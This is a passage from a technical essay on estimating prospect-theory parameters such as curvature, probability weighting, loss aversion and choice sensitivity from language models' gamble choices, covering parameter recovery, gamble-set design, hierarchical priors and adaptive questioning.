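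Refitting Wang and colleagues' data with μ free would be a direct test, and it needs no new answers from the models. If noise is the explanation, μ should fall well below 1, α should rise, and the fit should improve. If α stays near 0.5 and μ near 1, noise isn't responsible. Their narrow confidence intervals can't show whether it is. The interval for Qwen2.5-32B's α runs from 0.591 to 0.605, but it comes from simulated choosers that all have μ = 1, so it includes no uncertainty about μ.

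### Fixing μ with scaled amounts

As a check on their main results, Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with μ fixed at 1. Their scaled payoffs were never above 1, and in this version α came out far too high for several models. In another version, they fixed α, γ and λ at 1 and estimated only μ. The table compares these two versions for choices between stated probabilities.

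| Language model | μ when α = 1 | α when μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 391 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 338 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 95 | 294 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 277 |

An α of 338 would mean that $100 is worth about a million times as much as $96. That is implausible as a description of GPT-5.1's attitude to money, but the equations can explain the estimate. Suppose Ge and colleagues scaled the amounts to 1 and 0.96 in the choice between a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96. For a chooser with α = 1 and no probability weighting, the two gambles then differ in value by only 0.0036. With μ = 1, this chooser would take the $100 gamble 50.1% of the time, whereas GPT-5.1 takes it almost every time.

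Since μ can't rise, the fit increases the difference in value by raising α until the $96 is worth almost nothing. With GPT-5.1's fitted values, the predicted share rises to 57%. Raising α further has almost no effect, because 0.96^277 and 0.96^391 are both close to zero. We can therefore learn very little about the language models from the differences between the values in the last column.

Wang and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both fixed μ at 1, but this moved α in opposite directions because the meaning of μ = 1 depends on the unit in which amounts are stated. Wang and colleagues used amounts of up to $1,700, where μ = 1 represents a very consistent chooser, so α has to fall to fit erratic answers. Ge and colleagues used amounts no larger than 1, where μ = 1 represents a very erratic chooser, so α has to rise to fit consistent answers. If Wang and colleagues had stated their amounts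 in hundreds of dollars, a risk-neutral chooser with μ = 1 would have taken K in the first pair only 52% of the time.

Fixing curvature can distort μ in the same way. When Ge and colleagues fixed the other parameters at 1, the estimate of μ for their human participants was 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, which would mean people were choosing at random. When they also estimated α and γ, with separate sensitivities for gains and losses, the sensitivity for gains was 96. People's choices between gains were systematic but didn't follow average payoffs, and the version with only μ could represent that only as randomness.

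### Loss aversion or sensitivity to losses

Because choices between losses depend only on the product λμ, fixing μ at 1 turns λ into the sensitivity parameter for losses. This explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues also classed as a reasoning model, had an α of 0.74 and a λ of 1,000 in the fit with μ = 1. The high λ lets the equations reproduce consistent choices between losses, but it doesn't show that the model gives losses a thousand times the weight of gains.

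The same problem affects their standard version of prospect theory, in which α, γ, λ and μ are all free. They report that its parameters can be very different from those of their preferred version, which has separate sensitivities for gains and losses, and they attribute the difference to λ and μ being confounded for losses. The table shows some of the estimates for stated probabilities.

| Chooser | α, separate sensitivities | α, standard version | Loss sensitivity ÷ gain sensitivity | λ, standard version |
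|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 3.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 66 |

The confounding of λ and μ can't be the full explanation, because none of these gambles is mixed. In the standard version, the sensitivity is μ for gains and λμ for losses, while the other version has a separate parameter for each. On these gambles, the two versions are therefore the same model, apart from the limits on the parameters. An exhaustive search should find essentially the same α and γ in both, and λ should equal the loss sensitivity divided by the gain sensitivity, as happened for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

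For the other three, the searches must have stopped at different solutions. The two solutions for people have the same error (0.004), but the one with α = 0.87 has a higher correlation between predicted and observed choice rates (0.79 versus 0.67).

The solution with α = 0.04 is a strange description of people. It implies that $3,500 is worth 98.6% as much as $5,000, and its γ of 0.13 gives an 80% chance a weight of only about 1%. But for a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500, it makes nearly the same prediction as the solution with α = 0.87. With the published parameters, the first solution predicts that 38% of people take the gamble, and the second predicts 36%.

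The two solutions predict different choices when the same amounts are losses. The solution with α = 0.87 has a loss sensitivity of 0.01, so it predicts that half of people will gamble on an 80% chance of losing $5,000 instead of accepting a sure loss of $3,500. The solution with α = 0.04 has a λμ of about 32 and predicts that practically everyone will gamble. These predictions can't both be close to the truth, so it is puzzling that the solutions have equal errors. Ge and colleagues calculated error on choices that they held out of the fit, which may not have included this question. The observed share of people who gambled on it would be enough to reject at least one solution.

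## Do the gamble sets used on language models recover known parameters?

Researchers can work out much about how well a set of gambles will recover parameters before any language model answers it. They assume true parameter values, calculate how often a chooser with those values would pick each option, and check how much those rates would change if a parameter changed slightly. The result depends heavily on the chooser. The 35 pairs of gambles that Wang and colleagues used can recover λ well for a chooser who resembles Tversky and Kahneman's participants and answers with some noise. But if a language model calculates average payoffs and never varies its answers, its choices on the same gambles are consistent with wide ranges of α, γ and λ.

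### What one question contributes

Under the logit rule, the information in a set of gambles is

I = Σ n · P(1 − P) · g gᵀ

The sum runs over the distinct questions. For each question, n is the number of independent answers and P is the predicted probability of picking one of the two options. The gradient g contains the slope of μΔV with respect to each parameter, and g gᵀ is the matrix of their pairwise products. The inverse of I approximates the variances of the maximum likelihood estimates, so more information means smaller standard errors.

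For the choice between K and U in the worked example, with the 1992 values and μ = 1, the slopes are:

| Parameter | Change in μΔV per unit increase |
|---|---|
| α | 2.88 |
| γ | 0.37 |
| λ | −3.40 |
| μ | 0.32 |

Raising α by 0.01 increases μΔV by about 0.029. Raising λ by 0.0085 at the same time cancels the increase, so the predicted choice rate does not change. One question therefore measures only one combination of the four parameters.

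Repeating the question raises n but leaves g unchanged, so 256 answers measure the same combination more precisely but give no information about the others. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) compared 60 distinct choices with 15 choices repeated four times each, using an expected-utility model with only α and μ. The distinct choices gave equal or better estimates on every measure and helped most with μ, the consistency parameter. The advantage became trivial in much larger samples.

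The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the chooser is evenly split and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so an answer to an evenly split question counts about 25 times as much, for the same slopes. When a language model gives the same answer every time, P(1 − P) is close to zero and each question shows only that one option is worth more than the other. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out that if every choice goes to the higher-valued option, raising μ always improves the fit. The estimate of μ then rises to whatever limit the researcher has set.

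The number of distinct questions also limits how many parameters can be recovered, because each question measures one combination of them. For gains, Ge and colleagues' three pairs are the minimum needed to recover α, γ and the sensitivity. Having enough questions doesn't guarantee that they measure usefully different combinations. The seven mixed gambles in Wang and colleagues' set all use 50% probabilities, which cannot separate γ from μ, so those questions can determine at most three parameters.

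Olschewski and colleagues give an example with two questions and two parameters, α and μ. The first question is a choice between a 37% chance of 18 (otherwise 41) and a 2% chance of 8 (otherwise 56). The second is a choice between a 76% chance of 27 (otherwise 47) and a 12% chance of 29 (otherwise 45). A risk-averse chooser (α = 0.8, μ = 0.12) and a risk-seeking one (α = 1.2, μ = 0.0188) both take the second option about 74% of the time in the first question and 63% of the time in the second. The two choosers' unrounded rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a researcher would need more than 10,000 answers to each question to tell them apart reliably.

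### How much human gamble sets differ

Stephen Broomell and Sudeep Bhatia compared gamble sets for prospect theory in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data* (2014). They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choices predicted by two sets of parameters, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then scored each gamble set by averaging this divergence over many pairs of parameter sets. When two parameter sets are close together, the divergence depends on the same matrix I as above.

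According to Olschewski and colleagues, the main finding of that comparison was that gamble sets researchers had built by rules of thumb did no better than random gambles at estimating prospect theory's parameters. Olschewski's team then applied the measure to their own two-parameter model and ran recovery simulations. Each simulated chooser had an α of 0.8 or 1.2, made 60 choices, and took the higher-valued option about 80% of the time. The team ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of gamble set and α.

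| Gamble set | Discrimination score | Average error in α | α wrong by more than 0.2 | Average error in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 46% | 72% of fits | 447% |
| No clearly inferior options | 86 | 21% | 42% of fits | 168% |
| Switching | 191 | 12% | 17% of fits | 76% |

An error of 0.2 is enough to make a risk-averse chooser look risk neutral. Glöckner and Pachur, among others, have used the published set in the middle row. Olschewski and colleagues built the switching set so that the better option in every pair changes somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8. In the other two sets, many pairs have the same better option at every reasonable α, so choices between them reveal little about α. The Holt and Laury price list, repeated six times to give 60 choices, scored 172.

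The published set did twice as well as random gambles here, while Broomell and Bhatia found no such advantage, but the models differ. Prospect theory has at least one more parameter to estimate, even for gains. Olschewski and colleagues expect recovery to be worse for it, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on how accurately its parameters can be recovered.

A single score also hides differences between choosers, as Sloman and colleagues point out about Broomell and Bhatia's measure. In three published gamble sets, including Stott's, choice rates generally changed little with α when α was low, as in Sloman and colleagues' random gambles. A low α is therefore hard to recover from choices on gambles that researchers use.

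### The Tanaka lotteries

The 35 pairs that Wang and colleagues took from Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen form three lists. Two lists of 14 rows each concern gains and are meant to measure α and γ. The third has seven rows, all mixed gambles, and is the only list in which λ affects choices. Each option in the third list is an even chance of winning or losing the amounts shown. The last column assumes α = 0.88.

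| Row | Option K | Option U | U is better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win $25 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | win $4 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 1.48 |
| 3 | win $1 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $21 | 1.69 |
| 4 | win $1 or lose $4 | win $30 or lose $16 | 2.34 |
| 5 | win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $16 | 3.62 |
| 6 | win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $14 | 4.78 |
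| 7 | win $1 or lose $8 | win $30 or lose $11 | 9.40 |

Suppose the true values are the 1992 ones, with μ = 1, and the researcher collects 256 independent answers per row. The information formula then gives λ a standard error of 0.03 if the other parameters are known, or 0.06 if α and μ must be estimated from these seven rows alone. The 28 rows about gains also carry some information about α and μ, so the true figure lies between the two. This is good recovery of λ, easily precise enough to tell 2.25 from 1. With one answer per row, as in a study of people, the standard error would be between 0.4 and 0.9.

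The result changes as the chooser becomes more consistent. The next table keeps the other parameters known and varies only μ.

| μ | Rows where U's share is between 1% and 99% | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | over 1,000 |

Precision improves at first because the slopes grow with μ and row 4 lies close to this chooser's point of indifference. The improvement is partly luck, because if the true λ were 2.0, no row would be close enough and the standard error at μ = 10 would be 0.6. At μ = 100 the answers never vary, and from all 1,792 of them we can conclude only that λ is between 1.69 and 2.34.

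The gap between rows 1 and 2 matters most for language models. A consistent chooser who takes K in row 1 and U in every other row could have any λ between 0.26 and 1.48, a range that includes strong indifference to losses, no loss aversion and mild loss aversion. A model that chooses by average payoff makes exactly these choices. If a model always took U, even in row 1, a fit would push λ down to its lower limit, because no row can distinguish 0.2 from 0.01. Two of Wang and colleagues' seven estimates of λ are 0.010, which they call boundary values.

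The two lists about gains have a similar gap. In the first, K pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, and U pays a prize of $68 to $1,700 with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. In the second, K pays $40 with a 90% chance and $30 otherwise, and U pays a prize of $54 to $130 with a 70% chance and $5 otherwise.

A noiseless chooser with the 1992 values for gains would switch to U at row 4 of the first list and row 8 of the second. Those switching points limit α to roughly 0.85 to 0.96 and γ to roughly 0.55 to 0.62. Together, the lists can narrow both parameters because a higher γ makes U less attractive in the first list and more attractive in the second.

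A chooser who goes by average payoffs switches at row 7 of the first list but never switches in the second. Even in row 1, where the prize is $54, U is worth $39.30 on average and K is worth $39. The second list therefore sets a limit on one side only, and a wide range of parameters predicts every choice in both lists:

| γ | Values of α that predict all 28 choices |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
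| 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.13 |
| 1.20 | 1.20 to 1.37 |
| 1.50 | 1.52 to 1.73 |

A fit could give α = 1.6 and γ = 1.5 for a model that only calculates expected values, and repeating the choices would not correct the error. Adding a few rows with prizes below $54 would fix this by making such a model switch. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed the lists for people, who mostly avoid risk in such choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer language models more often calculate expected values, so their behavior is likely to fall in the range these lists measure worst. Wang and colleagues told their two reasoning models not to calculate expected values, which may have kept those models out of that range.

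### Certainty equivalents and coin tosses

In designs that ask for certainty equivalents, 1/s² replaces the factor P(1 − P) in the formula, where s is the standard deviation of the random error in the amount the model states. Precise answers then add information, because a stated amount gives an equation, whereas a choice gives only an inequality. With 56 gambles, as in the studies by Ross and colleagues and by Hartley and colleagues, the cap on the number of parameters is not an obstacle either.

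The cap does not show which parameters the questions can identify. Ross and colleagues' gambles provide no information about λ, however often a model answers them, but Hartley and colleagues' replacement gambles do. If a model states the exact average payoff for every gamble in a set this varied, α, γ and λ must all be close to 1. Hartley and colleagues' narrow intervals around 1 are therefore more believable than equally narrow intervals from a handful of choices, at least as a summary of the answers.

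When a model accepts or rejects listed amounts, as in Ross and colleagues' study, its choices give a range for the certainty equivalent instead of an exact value. For the earlier gamble, with a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, that range was $82.29 to $100. If probabilities are undistorted, every positive α gives a certainty equivalent between $93.30 and $100, so the range rules out no positive α. Even if the model stated an amount, that amount would have to be precise to distinguish values of α, since α = 0.5 gives $94.23 and α = 2 gives $96.18. A gamble with more widely spaced outcomes is far more informative about α.

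Even-chance gambles against a sure amount are the weakest design for recovering parameters from a consistent chooser. If the sure amount is $0 and the gamble is a coin toss that wins g or loses l, the chooser accepts when g/l is above λ^(1/α). The choices can therefore identify only that threshold, not λ and α separately. A threshold of 2.51 fits λ = 2.25 with α = 0.88, and equally λ = 1.59 with α = 0.5. Walasek and Stewart avoided the problem by assuming that α is 1. When the sure amount is positive and the gamble pays a prize or nothing, the choices identify only w(0.5)^(1/α), which mixes curvature with probability weighting. Random error in the answers adds some information about the separate parameters if the stakes vary widely, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same question has no such error to use.

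### Why a bootstrap is no substitute

Wang and colleagues assessed their fits with McFadden's R², the average prediction error and a parametric bootstrap, none of which compares an estimate with a known true value. The bootstrap measures only how much the estimate would vary by chance if the fitted values were true. If other parameter values predict the choices equally well, the simulated answers cannot show which values are right, and a search that starts near the fitted values will keep returning to them. Ge and colleagues' interval for GPT-5.1, which excluded their own estimate, shows how a bootstrap can look precise around one of several good solutions.

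The problem is worst for a model that never varies its answers. Suppose a model chooses K in rows 1 to 3 of the third Tanaka list and U from row 4, and the fit returns λ = 2.0 with μ = 100. Every simulated dataset will be practically identical to the original, so refits with the same starting values will all return 2.0. The bootstrap interval will have almost no width, even though any λ from 1.69 to 2.34 would predict the same choices. Random starting values would widen the interval, but its width would then depend on where the search stopped.

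A recovery test exposes the problem because the researcher chooses several true values. With λ set to 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in turn and μ at 100, the simulated choices are almost always the same, so the fit returns the same estimate for all three. The search's starting values also matter. Olschewski and colleagues started their searches at the true values, which could make recovery look better than it is, although they report that random starting points gave similar results. When a fit has separate solutions, as Ge and colleagues' does, starting at the true values could completely hide a recovery failure.

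### A recovery study with language model choices

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, by Jeff Helzner (July 2026), combines recovery tests with choices from language models. It fits a subjective expected utility model, which has no γ or λ. In this model, choices depend on the chooser's own beliefs about probabilities, on utilities that run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and on choice sensitivity, μ.

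The basic simulation used 15 options and three possible outcomes, which leaves only one utility to estimate. Helzner drew true parameters from a prior distribution, simulated choices and refitted the model 50 times. The 90% intervals for μ contained the true value in 45 of the 50 runs, the expected number. The intervals widened as μ rose, and the fits underestimated its largest values. The fits recovered beliefs and utilities poorly. Expected utility multiplies the two, so a change in beliefs can offset a change in utilities.

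Choices with stated probabilities ought to help, because beliefs play no part in them. Helzner proved that enough varied gambles of this kind determine the utilities in principle, and checked that the simulated gambles met the condition. To measure the practical benefit, he drew 100 sets of true parameters and compared designs on each set:

- Going from 25 to 50 choices without stated probabilities reduced the error in μ by 27% (90% interval 15% to 39%).
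- Replacing 25 of those 50 choices with stated-probability gambles narrowed the intervals for utilities by 0.8% (0.6% to 1.2%). It didn't measurably change the error in either the utilities or μ.

Even when a parameter is identifiable in theory, 25 choices meant to reveal it can provide almost no information about it. Helzner didn't choose the gambles to be as informative as possible, so better ones might have helped more. A standard calibration check on 999 simulated datasets showed no problem with any parameter, including the poorly recovered ones. The check tests whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and very wide intervals can pass it.

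The application used two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles on urns, with about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. Helzner reran the recovery test at this scale, with 20 simulated datasets for each combination of model and task. The average error in μ was within 10% of the mean true value. The design's 30 options supply at most 29 independent comparisons, so it could not have determined the beliefs, which had 64 or 96 free parameters.

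The test is limited by its small number of datasets, 20, and by the range of their true values. For the insurance task, the prior put 90% of its values of μ between about 5.5 and 67, so only about one simulated chooser in 20 would have had a true μ above 67. Three of Claude's five estimates were between 71 and 73. The test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy in that range, and the basic simulation suggests that accuracy is lower there.

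For GPT-4o, μ fell as the sampling temperature rose in both tasks, with a probability of at least 98% that the overall slope was negative. The result for Claude was inconclusive. In the insurance task, a slope would have had to be about 12 times as steep as the estimated one for the study to detect it reliably.

The good recovery of μ probably doesn't carry over to the usual form of prospect theory, because Helzner fixed the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, which prevents the trade-off between α and μ that a power value function creates. The trade-off between beliefs and utilities is more likely to carry over. Stated probabilities remove the unknown beliefs, but a free γ replaces them with unknown decision weights, which multiply the values in the same way.

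## Better statistics or better gambles

Researchers have proposed two remedies for when parameters are recovered poorly from a set of gambles. The statistical remedy keeps the existing choices and uses outside information, usually about other people, to decide between parameter sets that fit almost equally well. The other remedy is to use better gambles. Statistical methods can help when each chooser has given too few answers, but they can't restore information that is missing from the choices because of how the gambles were designed.

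### Borrowing information from a group

Hierarchical estimation treats each person's parameters as draws from a group distribution, and estimates the group and its members together. In the simplest case, where both the group and the errors follow a normal distribution, each person's new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = q × own estimate + (1 − q) × group mean, where q = G² / (G² + s²)

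G is the standard deviation of the true values in the group, and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose λ averages 1.5 in a group, with G = 0.5, and one person's choices give an estimate of 3. If the standard error is 1, q is 0.2 and the new estimate is 1.8. If the standard error is 0.1, q is 0.96 and the new estimate is 2.94. The method therefore moves an estimate closer to the group average when the estimate is less precise.

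In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke attribute the better reliability of their pooled estimates to the group information, which breaks ties between parameter sets that fit a person's choices equally or almost equally well.

Whether pooling breaks a tie between parameter values correctly depends on where the group information comes from. For example, coin tosses can't distinguish λ = 2.25 with α = 0.88 from λ = 1.59 with α = 0.5 in a consistent chooser. If other gambles have shown that most people's α is near 0.9, the first pair is the better guess. But if everyone in the group answered only coin tosses, the group distribution is as ambiguous as the individual's choices, and pooling can't resolve the tie. Estimates from different sessions may still agree better, because pooling pulls them towards the same mean.

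Another statistical remedy limits how much stray answers affect the fit. Maximum likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. A choice lowers the log-likelihood by 3.00 if the fitted model gave it a 5% probability, but by only 0.69 if the model gave it 50%. In *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) added random choices to simulated data and found that even a small proportion of them badly impaired recovery, especially of choice sensitivity. Scoring rules that limit the penalty recovered the parameters much better. The study tested models of learning and of choices between earlier and later payments, so the size of the benefit for prospect theory is unknown. The remedy would suit data in which a program has occasionally misread a language model's answers, but it wouldn't show which of two parameter sets is right if both fit equally well.

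### What informative priors did to recovery

The strongest case against relying on statistics is Spektor and Kellen's *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (2018). They tested a method that fits a model to one dataset, turns the spread of the estimates into a prior distribution, and uses that prior when fitting new data. This resembles hierarchical estimation, except that the group distribution comes from earlier fits instead of being estimated along with the individual parameters.

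They began with four models of learning by trial and error. A simulated learner made 100 choices between two options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The simplest model had a learning rate and a choice sensitivity. The others added separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, a tendency to repeat the last choice, or both. The priors came from fits to data from 166 real people.

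Many of those fits had produced estimates at the limits of the allowed ranges, so the priors had large peaks there. Spektor and Kellen call this a chicken-and-egg problem because a prior built from unreliable estimates is supposed to make later estimates reliable. They measured recovery by r², the share of variation in the estimates that the true values explain. In the simplest model, a prior that matched the simulated population raised r² from 0.30 to 0.40 for one parameter and from 0.28 to 0.38 for the other. When the true values came from a uniform distribution, the same prior made recovery slightly worse. Across all four models, r² for individual parameters ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 in the separate conditions and was never above 0.48 with the conditions combined.

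Spektor and Kellen's second test used prospect theory with one α for both gains and losses, a λ, a μ, and no probability weighting. Simulated choosers could accept or reject 64 coin-toss gambles from an earlier experiment by Walasek and Stewart. In one condition, gains ran from $12 to $40 and losses from $6 to $20. In the other, these ranges were swapped. Spektor and Kellen fitted the model to the real participants' choices in each condition, built a prior that included the correlations between parameters, and simulated 1,000 choosers for each combination of gamble set and true distribution.

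The table shows the results for the condition with larger gains, when the true values came from the prior for that condition.

| Prior used in the fit | r² for α | r² for λ | r² for μ | 95% intervals that contained the true α, λ and μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 78%, 78%, 85% |
| From the same condition | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 59%, 66%, 57% |
| From the other condition | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 44%, 31%, 46% |

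The informative priors helped to rank choosers by λ and, to a lesser extent, by α, but recovery of μ remained close to nil. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who borrows a prior from a different population. Its intervals for λ would look precise to a researcher, covering on average only a tenth of the allowed range, but more than two-thirds of them missed the true value.

Spektor and Kellen conclude that statistical methods alone can't fix many of the problems of an uninformative design. They stress that the intervals missed the true values too often even when the prior was correct, but this part of their evidence is hard to interpret. By Bayes' theorem, when the true values are drawn from the distribution that the fit uses as its prior, 95% intervals must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, however uninformative the questions are. Rates of 57% to 66% therefore point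 to a problem in the calculation, perhaps because the program explored only part of the long, narrow region of parameter sets that fit well. A better calculation should give wider intervals that miss less often.

That correction would not fix the estimate of μ. With the uniform prior, the 95% interval for μ already covered 78% of the allowed range on average. Much of the difficulty also comes from the design, because coin tosses separate the parameters so poorly.

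### Changing the questions

Spektor and Kellen also tried changing the experiment for the simplest learning model. They used the mean of each parameter's estimated distribution instead of a single best-fitting value, so even the original design recovered the parameters better than in their first test.

| Design | r² for learning rate | r² for choice sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | 0.83 | 0.52 |
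| 200 choices between two options | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 100 choices among four options | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 100 choices, also showing what the unchosen options paid | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Showing the missed payoffs helped about as much as doubling the number of choices. Both gains were moderate, and even with 2,000 choices the interval for choice sensitivity covered a third of its range on average. Spektor and Kellen didn't try a better set of gambles for prospect theory. The evidence that gambles matter for α comes from Olschewski and colleagues' comparison of gamble sets, but their model had no probability weighting.

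A researcher can also choose each question in the light of the previous answers, a method known as adaptive design optimization. Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible parameter values.
2. For every gamble on offer, calculate how much its answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the parameters.
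3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the distribution with the answer, using Bayes' theorem, and return to step 2 until the estimates are precise enough.

For a choice between two options, the expected reduction is

H(average P) − average H(P), where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

P is the probability of choosing the gamble under one set of parameters, and the averages are over all the sets still possible. Suppose only two equally likely sets remain, α = 0.5 with w(p) = √p and α = 2 with w(p) = p². For simplicity, assume the chooser takes the option with the higher value 90% of the time.

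Under both parameter sets, a 30% chance of $40, otherwise nothing, is worth $12. If the alternative is a sure $10, the probability of choosing the gamble is 90% under both sets, so the expected reduction in uncertainty about which set is correct is zero. If the smaller prize is $10 instead of nothing, the gamble is worth $23.95 under the first set and $15.33 under the second. Against a sure $19, the probability of choosing it is 90% under the first set and 10% under the second, and the expected reduction is 0.53 bits out of 1. If the chooser takes the gamble, the probability that the first set is correct rises from 50% to 90%. The procedure selects gambles for which the remaining sets give different predictions, so a question would score zero if the choice were random under both sets.

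The best-known application to risky choice, *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* (2013), used simulations to show that adaptive questions could distinguish between expected utility theory, weighted expected utility theory, and the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory. This is a different aim, so the unknown in step 2 becomes which theory is correct, and the calculation averages over each theory's parameters.

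Questions that distinguish well between theories can be poor for measuring parameters. Suppose someone prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory can't explain this pattern with any α, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Prospect theory can explain it, but because every gamble here has a single prize, the same choices fit any α if the weighting function changes with it.

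To measure parameters, the researcher makes them the unknown in step 2. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes such a procedure for choices between earlier and later payments. The procedure selects each question to remove as much uncertainty about the parameters as possible. A researcher interested only in λ can average over the other parameters.

The usual procedure chooses each question only for what its own answer will reveal, which *Step-DAD* (2025) criticises as short-sighted. For example, suppose the aim is to measure λ without mixed gambles. A question about gains alone reveals nothing about λ, so the procedure assigns it no value at first. But that question helps to measure μ, which is needed to get λ from the product λμ that the loss questions measure. *Step-DAD* also notes that the heavy calculation between questions makes the traditional method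 impractical for real-time experiments. That matters less with a language model, since no participant is waiting.

The two remedies can be combined. Kim and colleagues used data from earlier participants to form the starting distribution for a new one, so that even the first question is well chosen. They demonstrated the method in a simulated experiment on visual perception. However, a starting distribution centred on typical human values could cause the method to use its early questions on distinctions that are irrelevant to a language model.

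### What population does a language model belong to?

In a hierarchical fit to human choices, the group is usually a sample of people. For language models, the group can be defined in at least three ways, and each gives the group distribution a different meaning.

Hierarchical estimation adds nothing when the sessions are repeats with the same weights, prompt and settings. Such sessions have no true differences between them, so the group's standard deviation G is zero and every session's estimate moves to the value that a single fit to all the answers would give.

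Grouping by prompt is more useful, because a model's choices often depend on the wording or the order of the options. A hierarchical fit could estimate the average α across prompts and how much α varies between them. But the average depends on which prompts the researchers write, and adding ten that encourage caution would change it.

Treating the models as the group is harder to justify. Several may come from one developer and share much of their training, so they aren't independent draws. They may also fall into separate clusters. If reasoning models have an α near 1 and conversational models an α near 0.5, a single normal distribution fitted to both will have a mean of about 0.75, and the fit will pull imprecise estimates towards a value that no model has. Separate groups would avoid this, if the researcher knows which group each model belongs to.

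Human data can't make up for choices that leave a model's λ uncertain. On the Tanaka lists, a model that always chooses the higher average payoff is consistent with any λ from 0.26 to 1.48, if α is 0.88. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the human value of 2.25, the most probable λ would be 1.48, which looks like loss aversion. With a prior centred on 1, it would be 1, which means no loss aversion. The model's choices are the same in both cases, so the difference would come entirely from the prior.

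### Gambles for a model that never varies its answers

Better gambles have a clearer benefit for language models, which can answer thousands of questions. But a consistent model's choices are informative only when the gambles are close to its point of indifference, where parameter sets that fit its earlier answers start to predict different choices.

Researchers can solve the prospect-theory equations for an amount that puts a gamble at a chosen distance from indifference. *Deciding to simulate*, a study of how people predict one another's decisions, did this with α = 0.8 and γ = 0.8 to make options that participants would accept about 75% or 25% of the time. With those values, an even chance of $37.26 is worth a sure $15. A language model that calculates average payoffs is indifferent at $30, so it would always take the $37.26 gamble. Researchers don't know a new model's indifference points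 in advance, so they have to search for them through the questions they ask.

Consider such a model, with no variation in its answers. One-prize gambles could show only that γ is 1 and that δ equals α in Prelec's two-parameter function, which leaves every positive α possible. Now offer the model a 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10, against a sure amount. The weight of the 30% chance is 0.3^α, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is

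c = (12^α + 10^α − 3^α)^(1/α)

This falls from almost $40 when α is close to 0 towards $12 when α is very large. For the model in the example it is $19, the average payoff. Each answer rules out part of the range:

| Sure amount offered | Model's choice | Values of α still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | any above 0 |
| $20.00 | sure amount | above 0.86 |
| $18.00 | gamble | 0.86 to 1.18 |
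| $19.25 | sure amount | 0.96 to 1.18 |
| $18.75 | gamble | 0.96 to 1.04 |

Four answers narrow an unlimited range to a width of 0.08. A sure amount below $12 or above $40 would have ruled out nothing. Adding any number of one-prize gambles would also have ruled out nothing, no matter how close to indifference they were.

Searching also takes fewer questions. To locate an indifference point to the nearest cent between $12 and $40, a fixed list would need about 2,800 sure amounts, whereas halving the interval each time takes 12 questions. With strict halving, however, one stray answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Adaptive design updates probabilities instead, so later answers can correct the mistake. Asking each question with the options in both orders would also guard against a bias toward the first option.

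Even this design can't measure μ if the model never makes an error. Suppose it chooses correctly in all 256 independent answers when the two options differ by one cent. With α = 1, we could conclude that μ is probably above 440 per dollar, but the answers would set no upper limit.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Some language models allow a different kind of measurement. If the prompt asks for a single letter, A or B, the researcher may be able to read the probability that the model assigns to each letter before it produces one. Dividing the probability of A by the sum of the two gives the choice probability without any repeated sampling. At a sampling temperature of 1, the logit rule then gives

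ln(probability of A / probability of B) = μΔV

Each question therefore provides an equation, even when the sampled answers would all be the same. If μΔV is 7, the model picks the less likely letter about once in 1,100 answers, so 256 samples would probably all be the same, as they would if μΔV were 12. The token probabilities distinguish the two cases, and could show whether a μ at the upper limit reflects an extreme preference or too few samples.

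This precision depends on the logit rule holding far from indifference, where the usual experiments barely test it. Some of the difference between the letters' probabilities may also be unrelated to the gambles. If the log ratio in favour of a gamble is 3 when it is option A and 1 when it is option B, then under a simple additive model 2 comes from the gamble and 1 from the letter or its position. Averaging over both orders removes that effect only if it is the same size for every question.

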